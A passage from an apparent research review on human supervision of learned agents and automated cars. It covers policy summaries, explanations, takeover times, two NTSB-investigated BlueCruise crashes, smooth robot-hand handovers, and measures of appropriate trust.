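Menkes and colleagues tested more directly whether users knew the particular situations in which an agent fails, because they knew exactly where their own agent failed. On a simulated four-lane motorway, it followed a well-trained policy except in the leftmost lane, where it switched to a crude policy built around a single action, either accelerating or slowing down.

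Their 160 participants each watched a summary of five episodes, which had scored either high or low on how well a program could learn the agent's behaviour from it. They then answered ten questions. For each, they watched two driving scenes that paused after a while, and chose the one in which they would take over. In five questions, one of the scenes paused just as the agent was about to act badly. The other five had no clear right answer, and Menkes and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

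People who had seen the high-scoring summary chose correctly more often (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise driving in the left lane as a reason to step in. The algorithm that selected the summaries had no information about where the fault was, so this result is a success for the method.

The test was easy, though, because anyone can see which lane a car is in, and "it drives badly in the left lane" is a simple lesson. Many of the failures that Lin and colleagues found in trained agents had no such description. Participants also had to pick one of two scenes in each question, so someone who guessed would be right half the time, and someone who wanted to take over everywhere could still get full marks. The study therefore can't show whether the better summary would prevent needless takeovers. It also can't show whether a summary is better than none, because every participant saw one.

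An earlier pilot study found a possible problem with including failures in summaries. Participants watched a summary of one agent and tried to pick it out from several that drove quite differently. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose scenes with collisions, regardless of how fast the agents drove or how they changed lanes. The collision seems to have distracted them from the behaviour that would have identified the agent.

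For a takeover, the moments before a crash matter more than the crash. A user who remembers that the agent failed to brake behind a slow lorry knows when to step in. Remembering only that it crashes will make the user nervous everywhere. Designers could try ending clips of failures just before the impact. Leaving failures out altogether would be worse, because users need to learn about them most.

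### Explaining individual decisions

Summaries show what an agent does but not why. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people understand an agent better if they also see the reasons for each decision. They built a simple strategy game on a map with four quadrants. The agent controlled a tank and chose which object to attack. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

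The agent kept a separate Q value for each of six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one, and chose the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

One kind of explanation showed these parts as bars. With invented numbers, attacking a large fort might be worth +90 for damage to enemies and −30 for damage to friends, and attacking a small fort +50 and −5. Viewers can see that the agent would choose the large fort because its total is higher, 60 to 45, despite the greater predicted damage to friends.

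The other kind was a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the scene that most affect the agent's Q values. The software altered one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or changing its health by 30%, and measured how much each Q value changed. Objects that caused larger changes appeared brighter on the map.

The 124 participants were not computer science students and had never taken a course in AI. Each group saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end they described in writing how the agent worked, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

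People who saw both explanations, the bars and the maps, wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. When Anderson and colleagues analysed each explanation separately, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.01) and the maps a marginal one (p = 0.09). But participants earned marks for describing general principles: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They could get full marks without knowing where the agent was likely to do badly.

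Predictions were much more mixed. At three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations guessed this from the health figures alone. Another, who had seen both explanations, tried to consider the agent's own health, who was a friend or an enemy, and which enemies had more health, and chose the wrong target.

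People who saw the bars also reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only the maps. People who saw both felt more time pressure than expected from the separate effects of the two explanations, although they had eight minutes for most decisions. These results support Menkes and colleagues' doubts about explaining each state to a user who has to decide immediately.

The bars did help participants predict one odd habit. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless they were the only enemies on the map, while most people expected it to protect its friends from them. At one decision of this kind, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, and most of those who were right had seen the bars. Still, Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group's predictions improved over the session, though the decisions varied a lot in difficulty, which could have hidden some improvement.

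The agent also had a flaw that nobody had planted. Its Q values greatly exaggerated the damage it would do to its own side. It had learned with Sarsa, which updates the value of each action using the value of the action the agent takes next. During training, some of those next actions were random attacks on its own side, and the penalties for them remained in the Q values after the random actions stopped.

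Only eight participants mentioned this flaw, and all of them had seen the bars, which displayed it directly. That is roughly one in eight of the people who saw the bars, though others may have noticed the flaw and not written it down. A policy summary would probably not have revealed it, because the flaw didn't make the agent attack its friends when it had an alternative.

### Learning from an agent's mistakes

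A user can also learn where a system fails by working with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people do this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a simulated adviser called Marvin rather than a reinforcement-learning agent. They use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

Objects passed along an assembly line, and Marvin advised whether each one was defective. Accepting correct advice earned a participant 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost her 16. She could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing. She had no way to judge the objects herself, so her earnings depended on knowing when Marvin was wrong. If the chance of an error is p, accepting the advice earns an average of

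4(1 − p) − 16p = 4 − 20p

cents. Accepting therefore pays when p is below 20%, which makes this a version of the takeover decision with a threshold of 20%.

People did learn, and on average their choices got closer to the best possible ones over time, but it could take a long time. In one case, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The participant first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to distrust it on those too, but then wrongly trusted it on another red one. She took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

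More complicated error patterns were harder to learn. People earned less when Marvin erred on two kinds of object (say, red squares and small circles) than when it erred on one. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, too. Bansal and colleagues conclude that it helps if errors follow a simple rule that always holds, so that the system isn't right about some small circles and wrong about others. They left out the lowest-earning quarter of participants to exclude careless ones, so the results may overstate how well people learn to predict errors.

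By that standard, users can learn to predict the clustered failures that Lin and colleagues mapped, but not the isolated ones. Errors will also look random to users who can't see what they depend on. The cooling agent BCOOLER read 50 measurements, probably more than an operator could follow at once, so even a simple pattern in its failures might have looked random.

Marvin also made mistakes often enough for people to learn from them in one session. If a user has to see five failures to recognise a pattern, she will need to watch about 5,000 episodes of an agent that fails once in 1,000. Policy summaries could shorten this considerably, but only if somebody has already found the failures.

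### When the policy changes

An update can make a user's knowledge of an agent wrong even if it makes the agent better. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 objects are small circles and that Marvin is wrong about all of them. The user has learned this, so she presses the button for small circles and accepts the rest of its advice. The designers then release a version that is wrong about only ten objects in 100, all of them large squares. With the payments from the experiment, she earns:

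| | Marvin's accuracy | Earnings per 100 objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version, and she knows its errors | 80% | $3.20 |
| New version, but she still expects the old errors | 90% | $1.20 |
| New version, and she knows its errors | 90% | $3.60 |

After the update, Marvin makes half as many mistakes, but the user's earnings fall by more than 60% until she learns the new pattern of errors. With a car, she would be learning from accidents or near misses. An update that removes some errors without adding new ones is much safer, because her old beliefs would at worst cause a few needless takeovers.

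Some updates make the agent worse, and *Assessing Policy Updates* examines whether people can tell. The 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid while it tried to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, they corrected the actions they disagreed with. The software then updated the agent by choosing, from a small set of policies trained in advance, the one that best matched the corrections so far.

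Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side before choosing between them. One group saw them on the board where its members had made their corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group had to accept the new policy and was told only that the agent had changed.

In the control group, the new policy was better in 74% of comparisons on the board where people gave corrections, but in only 65% when results were averaged over 18 boards. About a third of the updates therefore brought no overall improvement, even though they followed people's corrections.

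The two most informative groups compare as follows:

| Share of correct choices | Saw the same board | Saw the board with the largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The update helped, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| The update did harm, judged over 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

The researchers had told everyone that an update could make the agent worse. Even so, people who saw the same board made the right choice about harmful updates only 42% of the time, worse than chance. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps.

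That is probably only part of the reason. The gap between 74% and 65% means that at least a quarter of the updates without an overall benefit still improved the agent on the corrected board. Some participants must have seen an improvement there and wrongly expected it to carry over to other boards. A driver could make the same mistake if she corrects her car at one junction, sees it do better there the next day, and concludes that the update was good overall.

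People did not notice that the same-board demonstration failed to reveal a worse agent. They rated it about as highly overall as the group with the largest difference rated theirs, and higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Designers therefore should not choose explanations by asking users which ones they find helpful.

The more successful demonstration may be hard to use in practice. To find the board with the largest difference, the software had to score both policies by the same formula that defined a good result in the study. A designer who has such a formula already knows which policy is better and could reject a bad update without asking anyone. The method would be most useful when no formula captures what the user wants, but then the software needs another way to choose boards. It could look for places where the two policies act differently, although many of those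 differences might not matter.

This raises a problem for the view that takeovers should train the agent. The changes come from the user's own corrections, so she may be inclined to think the corrections worked. The policies in this study differed clearly in which balls they pursued and how strongly they avoided lava. Retraining on a few takeovers may produce smaller differences, which would be harder to spot.

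### Making the agent fit the user's expectations

A designer can try to make the agent do what the user expects, instead of teaching her what it will do. Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, in *Imagining In-distribution States*, give the example of a woman whose robot arm often carries cups of tea for her. She wants to water her flowers by turning the robot's wrist to pour while it carries a cup of water along the flower bed. She expects it to keep moving steadily because it always has. But its training penalised spills, and it never spilled anything in the runs she watched, so pouring puts it in an unfamiliar state where it may move erratically.

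Their method, IODA, works in four steps:

1. The software stores the states in which the user has seen the robot.
2. While the robot runs, a detector checks whether its present state is unlike the stored ones.
3. If it is, the software finds the most similar stored state and gives that to the policy instead of the real one.
4. The robot does what it would do in the stored state, while the user controls the wrist.

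IODA assumes that people expect a robot to act as it did in the most similar situation they have seen. Many of Lage and colleagues' participants reasoned this way, but the method may not suit people who reason from the robot's goals instead.

Eighteen people first watched a real robot arm carry a cup to three places without spilling. They then had to use the arm to pour a cup of small beads as evenly as possible into five containers. Each person used three versions of the robot: one with the original policy, one that stopped moving along its path whenever beads were spilling, and one with IODA.

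IODA matched people's expectations best and poured most evenly. With the original policy, the arm tended to drift away from the flower bed once the wrist had turned. Stopping worked better than the original policy but slightly less well than IODA (p = 0.02 for the pouring). Although a stop is a natural fallback for a robot that carries drinks, these users had never seen one, and many said they needed some trial and error to work out what was happening. Designers who add a fallback should therefore show it to users before the users need it.

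Sheidlower and colleagues also found that people poured more evenly when they rated the robot as behaving the way they expected. However, participants gave these ratings after pouring, so those who had poured badly may have been more likely to say that the robot had surprised them.

The study tested partial control, with the robot still moving the arm while the user turned the wrist. Something similar could happen when a user hands back full control, if she leaves the agent in a state it would never have reached by itself. The agent would be easier to supervise if it then behaved as she had seen it behave before.

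But IODA makes the robot predictable by hiding the real situation from its policy. This did no harm when the cup held beads. If it had held hot tea and someone's hand had been in the way, the policy's own reaction to the spill might have been the right one. For a car, the familiar state most similar to a partly blocked road might be an open road, and driving on would be predictable but dangerous. The method suits cases where the user is deliberately doing something new and can deal with the consequences herself, but it would be a poor choice when the agent is in an unfamiliar state because something has gone wrong.

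### A test that would settle it

In the studies that taught people about an agent, nobody took control of it while it was running. Participants looked at paused scenes, predicted moves or chose between policies, usually with plenty of time. The researchers had also made up, planted or selected most of the errors participants had to find. The worse driving agent in the study by Huang and colleagues is an exception, since its faults came from shorter training.

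A better test would let people take over from a running agent whose faults came from ordinary training. Researchers could find these faults by searching for starting conditions that lead to failure, as Lin and colleagues did. The lesson could use some failures from a cluster and the test could use others, to check that people had learned the pattern and not just memorised the clips. A comparison group would need to watch the agent operate normally for the same length of time.

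The researchers should also penalize the participant for each takeover, or she will have no reason to leave the agent alone. They could then count the failures she misses and her needless takeovers, and combine them into an average loss. They would also need to measure how often she fails when she has control.

Researchers have good reason to plant faults, because real failures are rare. Suppose that untaught users catch 50% of an agent's failures and taught users catch 70%. A study needs about 93 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, each group needs about 93,000 episodes.

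The researchers could avoid this by starting some episodes shortly before a known failure. If each participant supervised 20 one-minute episodes, one of which led to a failure, the study would need 93 people per group, or 186 in total. That is only slightly more than Menkes and colleagues recruited. Participants would still see failures far more often than the user of a good agent, so they would be more alert, but the study would show whether they had learned what to look for.

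A study of whether users can be taught to predict an agent's failures should report isolated failures separately from clustered ones. If taught users caught more of the clustered failures but no more of the isolated ones, teaching would still be worthwhile, but the designers would need a monitor or a fallback for the isolated failures.

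## Can users take over in time, and does control pass cleanly?

A user who correctly predicts a failure still has to take control before it happens. Most of the research on how quickly people can do this comes from driving simulators, with automation that is not known to use reinforcement learning. The findings probably apply to learned agents too, because a driver has to look up, think and reach for the wheel whatever program she takes over from. They don't establish how much warning a learned agent would give her.

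### From the warning to steady control

Suppose a driver is reading on her phone when the car asks her to take over because a lorry has broken down in her lane. She has to notice the request, understand what is wrong, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then do it. Finally, she has to stabilise the car at a safe speed and position. These steps can overlap, so her hands may reach the wheel before she has seen the lorry.

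Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the request, or from the start of the dangerous event if there is no request, to the driver's first intervention. This measure excludes the last step of the takeover, which comes after that intervention. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what its automation can handle.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one study, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign did so after 0.87 seconds. The longest average came from a study that gave people a 60-second countdown. They had no reason to hurry, so that average is weak evidence of how fast they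 could have taken over.

To isolate the effect of one condition at a time, Zhang and colleagues compared groups within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
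| A request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for signal type each come from five or fewer studies. Holding a phone affects takeover much more than watching a film on a fixed screen, presumably because the driver has to put the phone down.

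*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, also finds that requests shorten takeover times and that longer time budgets lengthen them. It estimates that each extra second of time budget adds 1.8% to the takeover time, so ten more seconds would raise an average of 2.7 seconds to about 3.2. The two analyses appear to disagree about traffic and urgency. Sekadakis and Yannis found shorter times in heavier traffic and longer times after urgent requests, while Zhang and colleagues found longer times in heavier traffic and shorter times in urgent situations. An urgent request is not quite the same as an urgent situation, which may explain part of the difference. Until someone resolves the disagreement, designers shouldn't count on drivers to take over faster in urgent situations.

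### Distance covered before the driver acts

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres every second, so it covers 98 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. If holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds, the car covers 146 metres before the driver takes over.

Suppose the request comes when the broken-down lorry is 150 metres away, and the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes hard, at 8 m/s². She needs about 82 metres to stop, so she must start braking within 1.9 seconds. A driver with the average takeover time hits the lorry at 79 km/h. The driver with the phone hits it at 127 km/h, because she has less than four metres left to brake.

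Averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual times could be much longer than the means in their meta-analysis, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% took more than 7 seconds and about 1% took more than 10. The situation was not urgent, so some may have taken their time.

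### Why touching the wheel is not enough

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes two common ways to decide when a takeover has happened. Some researchers count it from when the driver is physically ready, for example when she puts her hands on the wheel. Others wait for her first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

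Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition. They cite two studies in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly changed across situations, which suggests that people reach for the controls largely by reflex. If so, a driver with her hands on the wheel has noticed the request but may not know what to do about it.

The second definition has a similar weakness, because a driver who jerks the wheel towards an occupied lane also turns it by more than 2°. An earlier version of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), calls a response "rush control" when the driver has to make it before she fully understands the situation.

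Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations could produce both quick reactions and bad outcomes, so this does not prove that acting quickly causes crashes. But a designer who judges a warning by takeover time alone may choose one that startles drivers into acting too soon.

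### How much time to allow

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the situation, and another that concluded seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. The studies they list recommend between 5 and 15 seconds.

One of these studies tested four time budgets at 60 km/h:

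| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers given five times as long to take over took only one second longer to act. The extra time was useful mainly because it left them longer to correct a bad first move. The researchers recommended giving drivers 15 seconds.

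Liang and colleagues call this remaining time the takeover buffer when a designer plans for it in advance. Across the recommended budgets, the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, compared with a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. The evidence for this ratio is weak, because in eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Testing longer budgets might have produced a longer average buffer.

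A budget can also be too long. If a request comes well before any visible problem, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long this driver will need and add a buffer. A driver holding a phone would get an earlier request than one watching the road.

A designer can choose how much warning a driver gets before a motorway exit, because the car knows about the exit in advance. When an agent has to detect its own failures, the driver has at most the time between detection and failure. If the agent's confidence drops two seconds before a crash, the driver has two seconds, however long the designer thinks she needs. Designers who want to rely on takeovers should therefore measure how early the agent's warnings come, then decide whether drivers are fast enough.

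### Two crashes in which nobody took over

Average takeover times leave out drivers who never react. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two such cases in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways. BlueCruise is not known to be a reinforcement-learning agent, so these crashes are evidence about the people who supervise automation, not about how learned agents fail.

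The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on the evening of 24 February 2024. The Ford was travelling at about 120 km/h when it hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver mostly looked at the central screen, which would have been showing directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. He later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

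The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. A Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai at about 117 km/h in a work zone with a 72 km/h (45 mph) limit, and both other drivers died. A camera image from two seconds before the impact shows the Ford's driver facing forward and holding a dark object above the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she had probably been using her phone.

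Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The cars' failure to brake was partly by design, because above 65 mph (105 km/h) the cruise control did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford explained that the car might otherwise mistake signs or bridges for stationary vehicles and brake. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. Advocates of teaching want users to know about weak regions like this one, which is easy to describe.

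A separate emergency braking system could still have stopped or slowed the car, but only if the sensors detected a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, they registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres away, 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. The system called for a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The driver therefore had to notice the danger without help from the car.

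Shortly before each crash, another driver had avoided the same stationary vehicles. The driver in San Antonio changed lanes in time. The driver in Philadelphia reacted quickly enough to swerve round them, but then lost control of her car and hit the roadside barriers.

### What the monitoring missed

BlueCruise used a camera on the steering column to check where the driver was looking. If he looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, he got an alert. If he ignored it, the alerts became more insistent, and eventually the car slowed to walking pace or stopped. This fallback began only if the camera system detected that he was inattentive.

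A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car would travel about 164 metres between glances.

The driver in San Antonio got alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash and looked up after each. For the last five seconds, the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. In Philadelphia, it classed the driver as attentive with high confidence because it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

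Taking the wheel quickly when prompted doesn't show that a driver will notice a hazard. Data from earlier in the San Antonio trip show that BlueCruise twice prompted the driver to take hold of the wheel when it switched from hands-free mode to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. Both times he did so within two seconds, which is quick by the usual measures, but a few minutes later he didn't see a stationary car.

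### Causes, alcohol and recommendations

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display, because of overreliance on the automation. The Ford's inability to detect the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver's drinking. His blood alcohol was 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is impaired. Police examined the Ford's driver at the scene and found no signs of intoxication.

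In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made this worse. The NTSB also blamed distraction, overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to combine its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise. The car let her drive 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

Because people also crash after drinking without automation, the Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash that automation makes drivers inattentive. Two crashes also can't show how often this happens. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on how people behave with partial automation as mixed. The crashes do show that a monitoring system can report with high confidence that a driver is attentive when nobody is ready to take over.

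The NTSB recommended that Ford change the monitoring in its new cars to detect many short distractions that add up, and to distinguish glances at the road from glances at a phone. Drivers could turn off emergency braking, and the NTSB wanted BlueCruise to work only when it was on. It also wanted tighter limits on speeding with BlueCruise. It asked the national road-safety regulator to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and repeated an earlier recommendation for equipment that detects alcohol impairment.

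The San Antonio car's BlueCruise module saved no data about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the other crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB therefore also wants cars to notify the manufacturer of such crashes and to record what the automation and the monitoring system were doing.

These changes would make it harder to drive without looking at the road. They would help less when a driver looks at the road while thinking about something else, because a camera can track her gaze but can't measure whether she has understood what she sees.

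### Matching the operator's hand to the robot's

A driver who takes the wheel starts from wherever it already is, but someone who controls a robot hand with a glove has no such physical link. The robot's fingers may be closed around a cube while the person's are open. If the software copies the person's hand directly, its first command opens the robot's fingers and drops the cube that the person took over to save.

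Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, built a system called WHIRL that avoids this. It trains a robot arm with a 16-joint hand by reinforcement learning. The operator steers the arm with a 3D mouse and the fingers with a glove, and presses a foot pedal to take over. At that moment, t₀, the software stores the positions of the robot's finger joints, q(t₀), and the glove reading, g(t₀). From then on, it commands

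q(t) = q(t₀) + [R(g(t)) − R(g(t₀))]

The function R translates a glove reading into joint positions for the robot. At t₀, the two terms in brackets cancel, so the first command equals the robot's current pose. After that, the robot copies only the operator's movement since the takeover.

Take a single finger joint that the robot has bent to 60°, while the operator's finger corresponds to 20°:

| Operator's finger | Direct copying | WHIRL |
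| --- | --- | --- |
| 20°, at takeover | 20°, a jump of 40° | 60°, no jump |
| 30°, as she tightens her grip | 30° | 70° |
| 0°, with her hand fully open | 0° | 40° |

In the last row, the robot's finger stays 40° more bent than hers, so she may be unable to open it far enough to let go of something. She could release the pedal, close her own hand and take over again, much as people lift a computer mouse when they reach the edge of the desk, but the agent would have control in between.

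In *ROVE*, a supervisor pauses the agent while the operator copies the humanoid robot's posture, and a filter then smooths out the remaining difference. This keeps the operator's body and the robot's roughly aligned, which should make the robot easier to control, but it only works if the robot can safely wait. The filter also only slows the robot's move to the operator's posture. If the robot were holding a cube and the operator's hand were open, the robot's hand would open more slowly but still drop the cube.

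Operators need time to adjust even after a smooth start. With the filter, *ROVE*'s skilled operators still hesitated while they got used to the robot's position, much as a driver can have her hands on the wheel before she has worked out what is wrong.

With the pedal disabled, WHIRL's agents succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts on five tasks, such as picking up a cube, or opening a drawer, putting an object inside and closing it. The best of the other methods on each task succeeded in 63% to 83%. The closest comparison method also allowed takeovers but lacked WHIRL's learned model of how the task unfolds and when a person will step in. The results therefore support that model, but they don't test the smooth takeover. Yin and colleagues also used a single operator and trained each agent once per task.

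### When the agent may resume

The robot may also lurch when the user hands control back, if the agent's next command assumes the pose the robot had before the takeover. The simulated window robot deletes its outdated plan and makes a new one from current camera images. Where smooth motion matters, the software could also hold the robot's current pose until the agent sends a command close to that pose.

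The conditions for engaging BlueCruise are a practical example of a check before handback. The car must detect lane markings on both sides and be centred in its lane, and the driver must be looking ahead and applying some force to the wheel. All of these except the force on the wheel must also hold for as long as BlueCruise stays on. The conditions are sensible but incomplete. In Philadelphia, hands-free mode became active 86 seconds before the crash, at 126 km/h, with an impaired driver. The monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment, and BlueCruise did not require emergency braking to be on.

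The check also has to cover the agent's own abilities. A learned agent trains mostly in states that it reaches on its own, and a user can leave it in a state outside that set. For example, she might rescue a slipping cube but leave it held by one corner, between two fingers that the agent never uses together. The immediate danger has passed, but the agent may not have learned to carry a cube that way.

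During WHIRL's training, the operator took over only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, and returned control once she had averted the failure. This fixed rule keeps takeovers short and gives the agent practice at continuing from the states she leaves it in. The rule is riskier for a finished agent that has only trained alone, because it may be unable to continue even after the operator has averted a failure.

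In the takeover rule, the value of taking over includes what happens after the handback, so keeping control a little longer can be worthwhile. Suppose a failure loses 100, and the agent would fail 10% of the time from the awkward grip but 1% from a normal one. Handing back immediately has an expected loss of 10. If the user regrips the cube first, and this always works and takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2. The user should therefore spend the last part of a takeover returning the robot to a state familiar to the agent, if she knows which states those are.

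Software could help her with this. The robots in the ring-threading study took back control only when their estimated risk was low and their intended action was close to the user's. WHIRL's model predicts the probability that a person will take over at the next step. Yin and colleagues use this prediction in training to steer the agent away from risky states, but it could also be used to block a handback that would probably lead straight to another takeover. Such predictions are least reliable in states unlike those in the training data, so the software should also check whether a state is unfamiliar and, if it is, leave the user in control.

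Designers can avoid some of these problems. *ROVE*'s operators keep control until the task is finished, so the agent never has to resume mid-task. This works for short tasks such as putting bread in a toaster, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that drives for hours. The alternative is to start some training episodes from the states in which users hand back control, which the handover log should contain.

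### Testing both handovers with learned agents

An experiment could use a driving simulator and a learned agent whose faults came from ordinary training. The agent's failure detector would prompt some participants to take over, while others would have to notice trouble themselves. The researchers would record when each driver looked up, touched the wheel and made a first deliberate input, and when the car was stable again. They would count drivers who never responded as failures rather than leave them out of the average.

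The researchers can also use a simulator to find out what would have happened without a takeover. At each takeover, the software can save the exact state and run the agent from it many times without the driver. If the agent crashes in 30% of those runs, the takeover was probably needed. The researchers can do the same at each handback, and compare how often the agent fails when it starts from a state the driver left it in and when it starts from a similar state it reached by itself. A large difference would show that handback needs its own training or checks.

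To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of drivers fail to take over in time, the study would need about 300 people, each taking over once, with no failures. Only the first takeover represents a driver who is not expecting one, because Zhang and colleagues found that people were one second faster at their second. Many existing studies had about 20 participants. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

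The drivers would also need time to get used to the agent. The car in San Antonio had covered nearly 12,000 miles, and its driver had owned it since it was new. Someone who has been in a simulator for half an hour and knows researchers are watching will probably be more alert than he was. Researchers could bring the same people back over several weeks of uneventful driving before the first failure.

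A smaller experiment would be enough for robots. Operators could take over at random moments while the robot holds an object, with WHIRL's correction switched on in half of the trials. Researchers would measure the largest sudden movement and count dropped objects, both when the operator takes over and when the operator hands control back.

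## Do people trust these agents appropriately?

A user's trust in an agent is appropriate when her reliance on it matches its reliability. Even if she can predict the agent's failures and take control in time, she may leave it alone when she shouldn't, or interrupt it when it is doing well. Researchers can easily ask how much she trusts the agent or count how often she takes over, but they can't determine from either whether her trust is appropriate.

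The trust people report doesn't always reflect differences that appear in their takeover decisions. This happened when Huang and colleagues used critical states to teach people. Takeover counts have a different problem, as a small example shows.

### Needed and needless takeovers

Suppose Anna and Ben each supervise the same agent in the same 20 situations. If nobody took over, the agent would fail in ten and do well in the other ten.

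| | Takes over where the agent would fail | Takes over where it would do well | Total takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 |

Anna and Ben each take over from the agent in half of all cases, but Ben could do equally well by tossing a coin. Two rates distinguish them: the catch rate is the share of failing cases in which the user takes over, and the needless takeover rate is the share of sound cases in which the user does so. Anna's catch rate is 80% and her needless takeover rate is 20%, while Ben's rates are both 50%. When the two rates are equal, a user's takeovers are unrelated to how well the agent is doing.

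*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard for agents that operate a computer. It defines reliance as appropriate when users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones.

How much Anna's judgement is worth depends on how often the agent fails. Take the figures from the first worked example, in which a failure loses 100, a takeover loses 4, and the user fails 1% of the time when she has control. The average loss per situation is then:

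| | Agent would fail in 1% of situations | 5% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 1.23 | 2.15 | 12.5 |
| Ben | 3.00 | 5.00 | 27.5 |
| Someone who never takes over | 1.00 | 5.00 | 50 |
| Someone who always takes over | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 |

At a 5% failure rate, Anna loses less than half as much as anyone else. At 1%, she would do slightly better never to take over, because a takeover is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is above 5%, and only about 4% of her takeovers would prevent a failure. A user therefore needs better judgement to usefully supervise a very reliable agent than a mediocre one.

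Users also differ in caution. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates caution from the ability to tell cases apart. It measures that ability by

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(needless takeover rate)

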